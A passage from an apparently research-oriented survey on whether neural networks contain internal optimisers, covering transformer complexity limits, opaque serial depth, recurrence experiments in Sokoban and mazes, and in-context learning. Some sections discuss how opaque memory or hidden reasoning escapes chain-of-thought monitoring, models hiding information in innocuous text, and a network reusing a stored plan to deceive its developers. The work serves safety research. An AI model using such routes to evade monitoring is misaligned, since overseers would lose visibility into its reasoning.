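To make this exact, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits and ask how a circuit must grow as its input gets longer. The class $AC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuit for a million-bit input has no more levels than the one for ten bits, although it can be much wider. $TC^0$ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. $NC$ lets the depth grow, but only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, which is very slow. $P$ contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that $P$ is larger than $NC$ and $NC$ larger than $TC^0$, but nobody has proved either.

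*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that earlier work had placed transformers that answer immediately inside $TC^0$. That result allows activation precision to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to store a position in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fixes the number of bits, as real hardware does, and gets the smaller class $AC^0$.

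A shell game with five cups illustrates these limits. Given a list of instructions that each rearrange the cups, the task is to say where every cup ends up. This problem lies outside $AC^0$ and, theorists conjecture, outside $TC^0$ as well. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. But the required depth grows slowly with the length of the list. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of a thousand.

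Written steps enlarge the class, by an amount that depends on how many there are:

| Written steps, for an input of length $n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal (precision grows slowly) | Li and colleagues (fixed precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within $TC^0$ | Within $AC^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Within $L$, the problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of memory | Still within $AC^0$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve in one reading, such as the cups | The same problems |
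| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $P$ | Everything that circuits of polynomial size can compute, which includes $P$ |

Behind the middle column is a general result about $t(n)$ written steps:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

The left-hand part means that any task a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) can do in $t$ steps can be done by some transformer that writes $t$ tokens, each recording one step of the machine. The right-hand part means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

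The limits hold for any choice of weights, so better training cannot remove them. The positive results depend on more specific assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention that averages equally over some positions and ignores the rest, bars each position from attending to itself, and slightly generalises the usual normalisation step. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them.

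Li and colleagues found the expected pattern when they trained transformers on synthetic data. Without written steps, the networks needed great depth to compose permutations, square repeatedly or compute a circuit's output, or failed altogether. With written steps, networks above a small threshold of depth could do all three. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, needed less depth. One layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. That problem is outside $AC^0$, so a fixed-precision network must fail at it on long enough strings, but the strings in the experiment were too short for the limit to matter.

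### How much depth planning needs

The results bear on internal optimisers because some kinds of planning seem to be inherently serial. A Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under chance, consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Planning means finding the actions that maximise expected reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is complete for $P$, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in $P$. So unless $P$ equals $NC$, no family of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can solve it in general. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, conclude that a network of limited depth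 would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that when actions have certain results, the problem can be solved very fast in parallel. To see how, let $V_k(s, s')$ be the highest total reward for getting from state $s$ to state $s'$ in exactly $2^k$ moves. Any route of twice that length has a midpoint $m$, so

$$V_{k+1}(s, s') = \max_m \left[V_k(s, m) + V_k(m, s')\right].$$

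Ten rounds of this method cover routes of 1,024 moves. With 1,000 states, each round takes one level of additions and ten levels of pairwise comparisons, so ten rounds take 110 levels. Each round requires about a billion additions, because the method considers every start, end and midpoint. The method fails when moves have random outcomes, because there is no longer a single route to cut in half. The best action at any point then depends on the values of all the states that could come next.

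Mazes and Sokoban puzzles have no element of chance, so the theorem about Markov decision processes does not show that they need great depth. But the fast method needs a list of all the states, and even a small Sokoban board has a vast number of them. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) compared versions of the planning problem with different representations and types of policy, and found complexities ranging from highly parallelisable to exponential space. Planning therefore needs depth in only some of these versions.

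### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one human-readable step and the next. Unlike a theorem about ever longer inputs, it gives a number for a particular model.

Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design. They therefore count levels in a circuit made of simple operations. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters is

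$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size poly}(S)} \;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network. The limit on size rules out the giant lookup tables that are shallow enough to get past a penalty on depth alone. To get from here to opaque serial depth, someone marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens. Every readable point is then a function of the readable points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among those functions.

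Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, however, and a network's own code already describes one. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, every neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function. The four neurons work in parallel, so this takes 2 levels.
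2. In the second, every neuron multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds them in pairs (2 levels) and applies the function (1 level), which makes 4.
3. The output neuron multiplies four values and adds them in pairs, which takes 3.

The total is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

They did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. The smallest, with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text of $T$ tokens and each have a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$, which is 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Together, the layers contribute $22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 = 4{,}442$. Reading in the token, a final normalisation and the choice of output add 48, for a total bound of 4,490. The bound for the model with 27 billion parameters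 is 11,662, only 2.6 times as high for about 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds just eight levels to the smaller model's bound. They also published a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, but it overestimates the Gemma 3 figures by about 28%.

### How the measure grows in other designs

Scaling up a transformer increases its opaque serial depth slowly, but some design changes increase it greatly. In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of activations at each position, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. $O(\cdot)$ gives the growth rate without constant factors.

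| Design | Opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in readable tokens | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent layers | $O((L + T)\log D)$ | Up through the layers and along the whole text |
| Continuous hidden reasoning | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ | Up through all the layers again at every reasoning step |
| Persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Through any number of earlier uses of the model |

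In continuous hidden reasoning, the model feeds its last activations back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. If the billion-parameter Gemma took a thousand such steps, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A looped transformer, which runs its layers $k$ times before each token, multiplies the depth by $k$. With persistent opaque memory, a model can store activations, read them back in a later session, process them further and store the result. Of these designs, persistent memory best suits the network imagined in the arguments about speed penalties, which works out once how to deceive its developers and reuses the conclusion indefinitely.

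The formula for recurrent layers does not apply to every design called recurrent. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) discuss Mamba, a recurrent design that usually updates an unreadable state one token at a time. Its updates are simple enough that an equivalent computation can combine them in parallel, so they judge that Mamba has only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer. A recurrent state adds much more depth when its updates cannot be combined this way.

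Mixture-of-experts models split parts of each layer into many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on an untrained mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, and got a depth of 4,096. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has no experts, they got 11,268. They concluded that experts probably lower the depth. The comparison is rather uneven, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and its depth was calculated for a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 had 48 layers and its depth was calculated for its maximum of about 128,000 tokens.

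Later figures from the same program appear to show the opposite. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a depth of 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with experts and 13,750 for a 31-billion-parameter one without. They trace the excess to a step that sorts tokens by expert and then restores their order. The program counts this step, although it only makes the computation more efficient and adds no real depth. Experts work side by side, so a developer can use them to add parameters without adding layers, but neither comparison measures how much depth that saves.

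### When does an intermediate step count as readable?

All of these figures depend on which points someone marks as readable, and a text-diffusion model shows how much that choice can matter. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, starts with a block of random tokens (its "canvas") and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. The vector is an average of the representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

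If people can't read these vectors, the longest path runs through all the revisions. With the maximum of 48 revisions, the program's bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read the vectors, the path ends at each revision, and the bound is 23,571, which is 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

To find out which is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens. Performance on mathematics, coding and science questions stayed the same. They then checked which tokens survived in responses to 800 user prompts. Even at the first revision, over 85% matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. This is good evidence that, on ordinary tasks, the model mostly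 uses the vectors to pass along guesses about its wording. It is weaker evidence about what the vectors could carry if training rewarded other uses, and Engels and colleagues say their argument "is not airtight".

Some of the examples look a little like search. In one, the researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning. For a while the model gave weight to two versions of the sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single digit. It settled on 9, worked through the reasoning later in the text, and then went back and changed the 9 to 8, which is correct. The researchers compare the first part to beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences and drops the weaker ones. But the alternatives in this case differed mainly in spacing, and the researchers found no convincing example of the model weighing two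 sequences with quite different meanings.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. A step counts as "natural-language-rooted" if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, and developers have since neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat that output as a different type of data. Natural-language-separated (NLS) depth is the longest path that avoids such steps. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as high-depth because its vectors are not text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more lenient and would still count mixtures of tokens in a chain of thought as readable.

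In another respect, the Redwood rule is lenient. It still counts the steps in a model's chain of thought if reinforcement learning gradually turns them into gibberish, because that outcome is hard to predict before training. A low NLS depth therefore guarantees that long computations pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

They also count differently. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately, and some calculations can run in parallel. For the billion-parameter Gemma 3, this gives $22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$, less than half the figure of 4,490 for the same model.

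The measure can also count depth that is useless for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, because each of its 61 layers contains two long normalisation procedures that contribute 100 levels each, or 12,200 across the model. Each procedure takes in just 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a plan. The researchers call the result a flaw in their definition.

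### From low depth to no internal optimiser

The opaque serial depth figures for current models do not show that a model with low depth is too shallow to contain an internal optimiser. They are upper bounds, so they can exclude only computations that need more levels than the bound, and many useful searches need far fewer. The route-planning method above finds the best 1,024-move route among 1,000 states in 110 levels. A transformer couldn't use its levels that freely, since most of them are taken up by fixed sums and normalisations. But if it needed two layers for each of the method's ten rounds, 26 layers would still be enough. It would be more likely to run out of width, because each round takes a billion additions.

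The same is true of tree search. If one layer can predict the result of a move and there are four possible moves each turn, looking five moves ahead involves 1,024 lines of play. A network could follow all of them in parallel, using five layers to predict the moves and a few more to compare the results. Each further move adds about one layer but multiplies the width by four. A limit on depth therefore restricts how far ahead a search can look much more than how many options it can compare, and width would often restrict the search first. Researchers have reported signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing transformer with no recurrence.

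Sheffield and colleagues also suggest tracking the largest amount of computation that any part of a system does without passing through readable text. By this measure, a standard transformer reading a long text scores about as high as a deeply recurrent model.

Theorems like the one on Markov decision processes concern methods that solve every instance, however large, but a trained network has a fixed size and only has to do well on the kinds of input it meets. Training is also an extremely long serial computation whose results are stored in the weights, so a shallow network may recall a good plan that it has too few layers to compute. Such a network would be closer to Millidge's amortised optimiser than to an internal optimiser, but the plan could be just as effective.

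Depth has even less to do with goals. A network needs hardly any serial computation to represent "reach something red" and prefer actions that lead there, and these theorems don't limit how many situations it does so in or whether the preference survives further training. The agent that went for the yellow gem would have been no safer if its network had been shallow. A limit on depth might make it harder for a network to reason at length about how to hide such a preference, but only if that reasoning requires many steps and the network hasn't already stored the conclusion.

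If the standard conjectures hold, the theorems show that no setting of the weights lets a transformer of fixed depth solve serial problems of every size in a single pass. A computation too long for one pass must carry its intermediate results through whatever links one pass to the next. If written tokens are the only link, those results must be in the text in some form. This helps anyone monitoring the model, though a model could in principle hide information in innocent-looking sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which language models mostly struggled to do so on tasks they could not manage without a chain of thought. A developer who adds an unreadable link, such as a recurrent state or a store of activations, loses the guarantee that intermediate results will be in the text, whether or not the model ever uses the link to search.

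## Experiments that vary recurrence and memory

A recurrent state is the most common unreadable link of this kind. Researchers can add one, remove it or change its size, and see whether this affects how much a network behaves like a planner or learner. According to the selection arguments, recurrence should make this behaviour stronger. The experimental results are broadly consistent with that, but networks without recurrence do better than those arguments would suggest.

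### Repeated computation in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban and other puzzles without giving them a model of the game or a search algorithm. They looked for three effects of planning: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and improving with more time to think. They chose not to define planning by its mechanism, partly because that would make it hard to classify a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

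Their agent is called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers has a memory laid out like the board, and each square of the memory updates from the squares around it. The agent has $D$ such layers, and runs the whole stack $N$ times before every move. If $s_t$ is its memory after move $t$ and $i_t$ is what it sees of the board, then

$$s_t = \underbrace{f_\theta(\dots f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t)\dots, i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}.$$

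The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times, so it does nine layers of consecutive computation per move. Its memory then carries over to the next move. Guez and colleagues compared it with other designs on levels with four boxes that none of the agents had trained on:

| Design | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
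| ResNet (deep feed-forward network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network (feed-forward) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (imagines future moves with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with an ordinary, non-spatial memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (built in the shape of a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (built to imitate a planning algorithm) | 12% | 56% |

DRC(3,3) learned much faster than the feed-forward networks but finished only three percentage points ahead of the ResNet. The non-spatial LSTM, which is also recurrent, did worse than both feed-forward networks, so recurrence helped only when combined with a memory that suited the puzzle.

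The three designs with built-in planning machinery did poorly in Sokoban, which matters for the proposal to hard-code optimisation so that a learned search adds little. On a simple navigation task that suited its machinery, VIN solved 97% of levels and DRC(3,3) solved 99%, so a learned procedure had little left to add. In Sokoban, VIN trailed DRC(3,3) by 43 percentage points. A built-in planner seems to reduce the incentive to learn another one only if it fits the task well. The comparison somewhat favours DRC, because Guez and colleagues tuned their general training settings on it, and I2A's original developers had reported 90% under different conditions.

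The networks also differed in size, which affects how remarkable the recurrent agent's win is. The original paper lists about 2 million weights for DRC(3,3) and 53 million for the ResNet. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that some of the published counts were typographical errors, according to the original team. In its replication, DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million weights and the ResNet 3.07 million. After 2 billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and the ResNet 97.9%. The gap was much larger on a medium-difficulty set, where they solved 76.6% and 59.4%.

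The medium set exaggerates the value of memory, though, because Guez and colleagues selected levels that are hard for a network without it. They trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped before every move, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The same network solved about 95% of the ordinary levels.

### Stacking, repeating and memorising

Guez and colleagues compared three agents that each use nine layers of computation per move, to separate the effect of repetition from that of depth. DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar score. When trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) reached 94% and DRC(3,3) reached 91.5%. Reusing weights within a move therefore sped up learning but was not necessary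 for the best result. All three agents carried their memory from move to move, so this comparison does not test recurrence as a whole.

They also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the small DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, a sign that it had memorised a good deal. For DRC(3,3) the gap was 6.5 points. They also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, and DRC(3,3)'s by only 3.5%. The larger agent has about 300,000 more weights and does about three times as much computation, so either the extra weights or the extra computation could explain these results. The agent with more capacity and more steps memorised less, which counts against the hope that more capacity will just mean more stored answers.

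### Time to think

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels with this delay, but the LSTM with a non-spatial memory did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examines this gain. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not have them. However, the time the agent needed for a level did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. If the agent searches, it apparently does so differently from A*.

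The agent also found a way to get extra time by itself. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started, even though every step costs 0.1 points. The researchers suspected that it was using these steps to compute, and tested the idea in several ways:

- Six forced steps of waiting removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent took the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
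- They trained new agents that could choose to wait, at a lower cost than moving. As waiting became cheaper, the agents waited more and circled less, while the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant.

This is good evidence that most of the circling is useful computation. It also shows a weakness in limits on computation per step. The ResNet does more consecutive computation per move than DRC(3,3), about 27 convolutional layers compared with nine, but it starts again at every move. DRC(3,3) keeps its unfinished work between moves, so it can exceed any limit on a single move by delaying. A penalty for each step does not prevent this. Finishing a level earns 10 points and six steps lose 0.6, so a six-step delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points.

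It is harder to establish from the agent's behaviour what it does with the time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and the study of circling both found internal plans in DRC agents. The circling study also found a plan representation in the ResNet, which computes it afresh at every move. Extra time is also not always enough. A version of the agent modified to accept larger boards was tested on levels where it must push boxes along a zigzag corridor. It solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited.

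### From small mazes to large ones

The Sokoban designs differ in several ways at once. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, using pairs of networks with the same number of layers. One network in each pair runs the same block of four layers repeatedly, while the other has separate weights for every block. The researchers trained both on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes, counting an answer as correct only if every square of the path was right.

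Both the recurrent and the feed-forward networks solved more than 97% of small mazes. On larger mazes, 44-layer recurrent networks solved 29.7% and feed-forward networks of the same depth solved 22.5%. The difference is modest, and repetition may not fully explain it. At this depth, the feed-forward network has ten separate blocks and the recurrent network has only one, so the recurrent network also has to find a more compact solution, which is itself supposed to favour general procedures.

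Running the recurrent network for longer made a bigger difference. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more. In another task, networks had to work out, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings could solve over 90% of longer strings when they ran for more steps. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never got above 53% on 40-bit strings. The advantage was smaller on chess puzzles, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say they do not offer a definitive answer to the question in their title.

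These networks' answers got worse if they ran for too long, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To address it, they gave the network the original maze at every repetition, so it always had access to the problem. During training, they also ran it for a random number of steps, then trained it to improve on whatever it had produced. This discourages the network from learning behaviour specific to one step, such as the fifth.

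With the change in training and repeated access to the maze, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without the change in training they solved 83%, and without repeated access to the maze they failed. Networks with both solved 74 of a hundred 201 × 201 mazes, and 20 of their 26 wrong answers had a single wrong pixel. They also solved some 801 × 801 mazes by running for 20,000 steps, the equivalent of 100,004 layers.

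Bansal and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of something close to a speed bias. They gave later repetitions more weight in the training loss, to push the network to finish sooner. These networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones. Training still found a procedure that worked on mazes well beyond the training size, but the penalty limited how large those mazes could be. This is one small experiment, and they call for a more thorough one.

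A network can solve these mazes without the kind of search an internal optimiser performs. The generator produces mazes without loops, so there is only one route between any two points. Filling in every dead end except the start and the finish, until none remain, leaves only that route. This requires checking only each square and its neighbours, and no step compares one route with another. Iteration is therefore evidence of a reusable procedure, but that procedure may have no options to choose between and no criterion for choosing.

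Knutson and colleagues (2024) argue that such networks fail to generalise and do not implement correct algorithms. *DART* (2026) addresses overthinking by changing the training rather than the recurrent design, on the view that invalid solutions vastly outnumber valid ones. Success in a long run on larger mazes of the same type is therefore weaker evidence of a maze-solving algorithm than it first appears.

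### Memory for learning within a task

In Sokoban and the mazes, the network can see the whole problem at every step, so its memory holds only unfinished computation. In other tasks, its memory also has to hold facts that are no longer in view. Storing these facts lets the network learn within a task, but it complicates comparisons with networks that have no memory.

Meta-reinforcement learning relies on this kind of memory. For example, an agent might have to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, with the better-paying machine changing from task to task, so that no fixed choice works across tasks. If the agent is recurrent and receives its last action and reward as input, training can shape its state into a running record of what has paid off. The agent can then still improve during a new task with its weights frozen. In some versions, the state also lasts across several episodes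 of the same task. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues trained recurrent agents this way in 2016. Gradient descent had produced networks that run their own learning procedure, the kind that Hubinger and colleagues considered closest to an internal optimiser.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, show similar adaptation in a more complicated setting. Their agents must find food and water and avoid predators in an arena of 96 × 96 squares, but can see only 9 × 11 squares at a time. When recurrent agents were placed in a new arena with their weights frozen, they first explored in widening loops and then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. Where they returned depended on a combination of factors, including how much they had already eaten at a place and the predators they had met there.

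When the researchers replaced the recurrent part with a feed-forward network, performance dropped sharply. This is weaker evidence about planning than the Sokoban results, because a feed-forward agent that sees only its surroundings cannot remember where it found food. It would do badly even if it planned perfectly over everything it could see. It is also unclear how the recurrent agent chooses a feeding place. It may predict the results of visiting each place and compare them, or it may have learned a rule such as "go back to a place with few predators and plenty left to eat".

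Simmons-Edler and colleagues also changed the size of the memory. Performance fell when they reduced it from 512 units to 64, but not when they kept all 512 units and pruned the network with a target of removing 90% of its weights. The number of values a network can carry forward may therefore matter more than the number of weights that process them. The evidence is only suggestive, because a smaller memory also needs fewer weights, and pruning did hurt the performance of a network with 128 units.

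Kirsch and colleagues (2022) also found that, in networks trained to learn from examples, the amount of state a network could access predicted better than its number of parameters whether it would become a general learner. Training data also have a large effect on whether this kind of learning appears. The result suggests that a design meant to prevent internal optimisers should limit what a network can carry forward rather than its total size. But a limit strict enough to prevent learning within a task would also make the network much less useful, since developers often want networks that can adapt to new tasks.

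### The feed-forward twin

Removing recurrence does not remove any particular computation from a network's reach. If a recurrent network updates its state by $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$, its state after three steps is

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_0), x_1), x_2).$$

A feed-forward network can compute the same thing with three copies of $f$ in a row, each given its own input. For any fixed number of steps $T$, $T$ copies are enough. The feed-forward version has the same inputs and outputs as the original, and if the original compares options and picks the best, the feed-forward version does the same in successive layers.

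For an 801 × 801 maze, however, the recurrent network stores its block once and runs it 20,000 times, while the twin would have to store 20,000 copies. The twin's size is also fixed, so a larger maze would need a larger twin. Removing recurrence therefore means that building a search takes more resources, as Millidge argued, but it doesn't prevent one.

Each of Schwarzschild and colleagues' feed-forward networks could have matched a recurrent network of equal depth exactly, by learning the same weights in every block. Gradient descent instead found solutions that worked as well as the recurrent networks' on small mazes but less well on large ones. Since both kinds of network could represent the better solution, this is the clearest evidence that recurrence changes which solutions training tends to find.

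He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove that no purely behavioural test at a chosen number of steps can distinguish certain recurrent networks from feed-forward ones. They compare a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feed-forward chain that has exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output after that many steps can tell them apart. The two differ in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that measures how much of a system's causal structure is lost when it is cut into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

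The proof covers a fixed delay, so giving a network more time can still be informative. The maze networks improved when they ran for longer, which an ordinary feed-forward network cannot do. But a deeper feed-forward network could reproduce the improved answers.

Even networks of the same design can be equally accurate but differ internally. When He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, all reached 100% accuracy. By one measure, the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An auditor who dissected one of these networks could not assume that the others worked the same way, let alone a feed-forward replacement.

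### Whose goal does the computation serve?

Recurrence and a larger memory make it easier for training to find procedures that continue across steps, and some Sokoban agents clearly use such procedures. Whether these networks have goals of their own is a separate question. The most direct evidence against a lasting goal comes from networks that solve mazes. Bansal and colleagues let a network solve a maze, then moved the finish two steps closer to the start, and the network corrected its answer within a few repetitions. They also put the internal activations from one maze into a network that was receiving a different maze as input, and the network solved the maze in its input.

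This procedure recovers from large disturbances and settles on the same kind of answer. But its target comes entirely from the input and changes with it. A network can therefore be strongly recurrent, run for thousands of steps and resist interference without carrying an objective from one problem to the next.

The Sokoban and foraging agents are harder to judge, because their rewards are the same in every episode and could have shaped a lasting preference. A finished Sokoban level always has a box on every target, so we cannot tell from ordinary levels whether an agent is trying to finish or to cover targets. Separating the two would require a change like moving the coin in CoinRun, such as a level where covering all the targets no longer ends the puzzle and the agent must do something else to finish. Running the same test on DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and the ResNet would show whether recurrence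 affects the goal an agent learns as well as how it computes its moves.

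## Experiments on networks that learn to learn from context

The foraging agents adapt to a new arena, but it is unclear what procedure they use. Researchers have learned more from simpler problems, such as predicting the next term of a numerical sequence, because statisticians already have good procedures for these and researchers can check a network's intermediate results against them. That is why in-context learning is the best-studied candidate for an internal optimiser. In the clearest cases, researchers can write down both the quantity the network reduces as it reads and the steps it takes to reduce it.

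### How attention can take a gradient step

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict sequences of vectors. In the simplest version, each vector $s_{t+1}$ is the previous vector $s_t$ multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus a little noise. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so memorising one was useless. A network had to estimate the matrix from the part of the sequence it had already read.

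One way to do this is to start with a guess $\Phi$ and measure its error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2.$$

Gradient descent then changes $\Phi$ to reduce the error. Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\left(s_{t'}^\top s_t\right).$$

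A single attention layer can compute this sum. Attention compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier positions, weighted by those comparisons. Here, the layer would compare vectors and add up the vector that followed each earlier one. The match is exact for linear attention, a simplified form that uses the comparisons directly as weights. Standard attention first applies a function called softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1.

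Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each number is double the last. The products of neighbours add up to $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 10$. With $\eta = 0.1$, one gradient step gives a multiplier of 1, so the prediction is 4 when it should be 8. Further steps raise the multiplier to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually close to 2. Dividing the 10 by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ gives 2 immediately. With vectors, this division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this multiplication, more closely with each layer, before a final layer takes a single gradient step.

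All this requires each position to hold both its own vector and the previous one, but an ordinary input has only one vector per position. An earlier layer therefore has to copy each vector to the next position.

### What the trained networks contained

The proofs concern weights that someone could set by hand, which training might not find. But when researchers trained a network with one layer of linear attention and supplied the vectors already paired, the trained weights had the same pattern as the hand-set ones. After the researchers fitted the step size and the starting guess, the network's predictions matched one gradient step almost perfectly. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers compared the weights themselves.

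In a six-layer network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer) with 16, with almost no loss of accuracy. The 16 numbers were hard to interpret, so the researchers used probes to try to read both the next vector in the sequence and the current vector after the matrix version of the division from each layer. Both became easier to read in later layers and with longer sequences, as the theory predicts.

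The researchers then trained standard transformers with softmax attention and up to seven attention layers. A probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so the copying step had formed. When each vector showed only part of the hidden state, a network needed to look further back, and the probe could recover about four previous vectors. If the vectors had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace a softmax layer after the first with a linear one with little loss. As sequences got longer, networks with three and seven layers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of the hand-built method did. The researchers had tuned that method for accuracy rather than for resemblance to the networks.

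The evidence for the deeper networks is good but less direct. Probes show only that an intermediate result is present, and another method of similar accuracy could produce a similar error curve. Swapping in linear attention shows that a layer does something linear, but not which linear computation it is.

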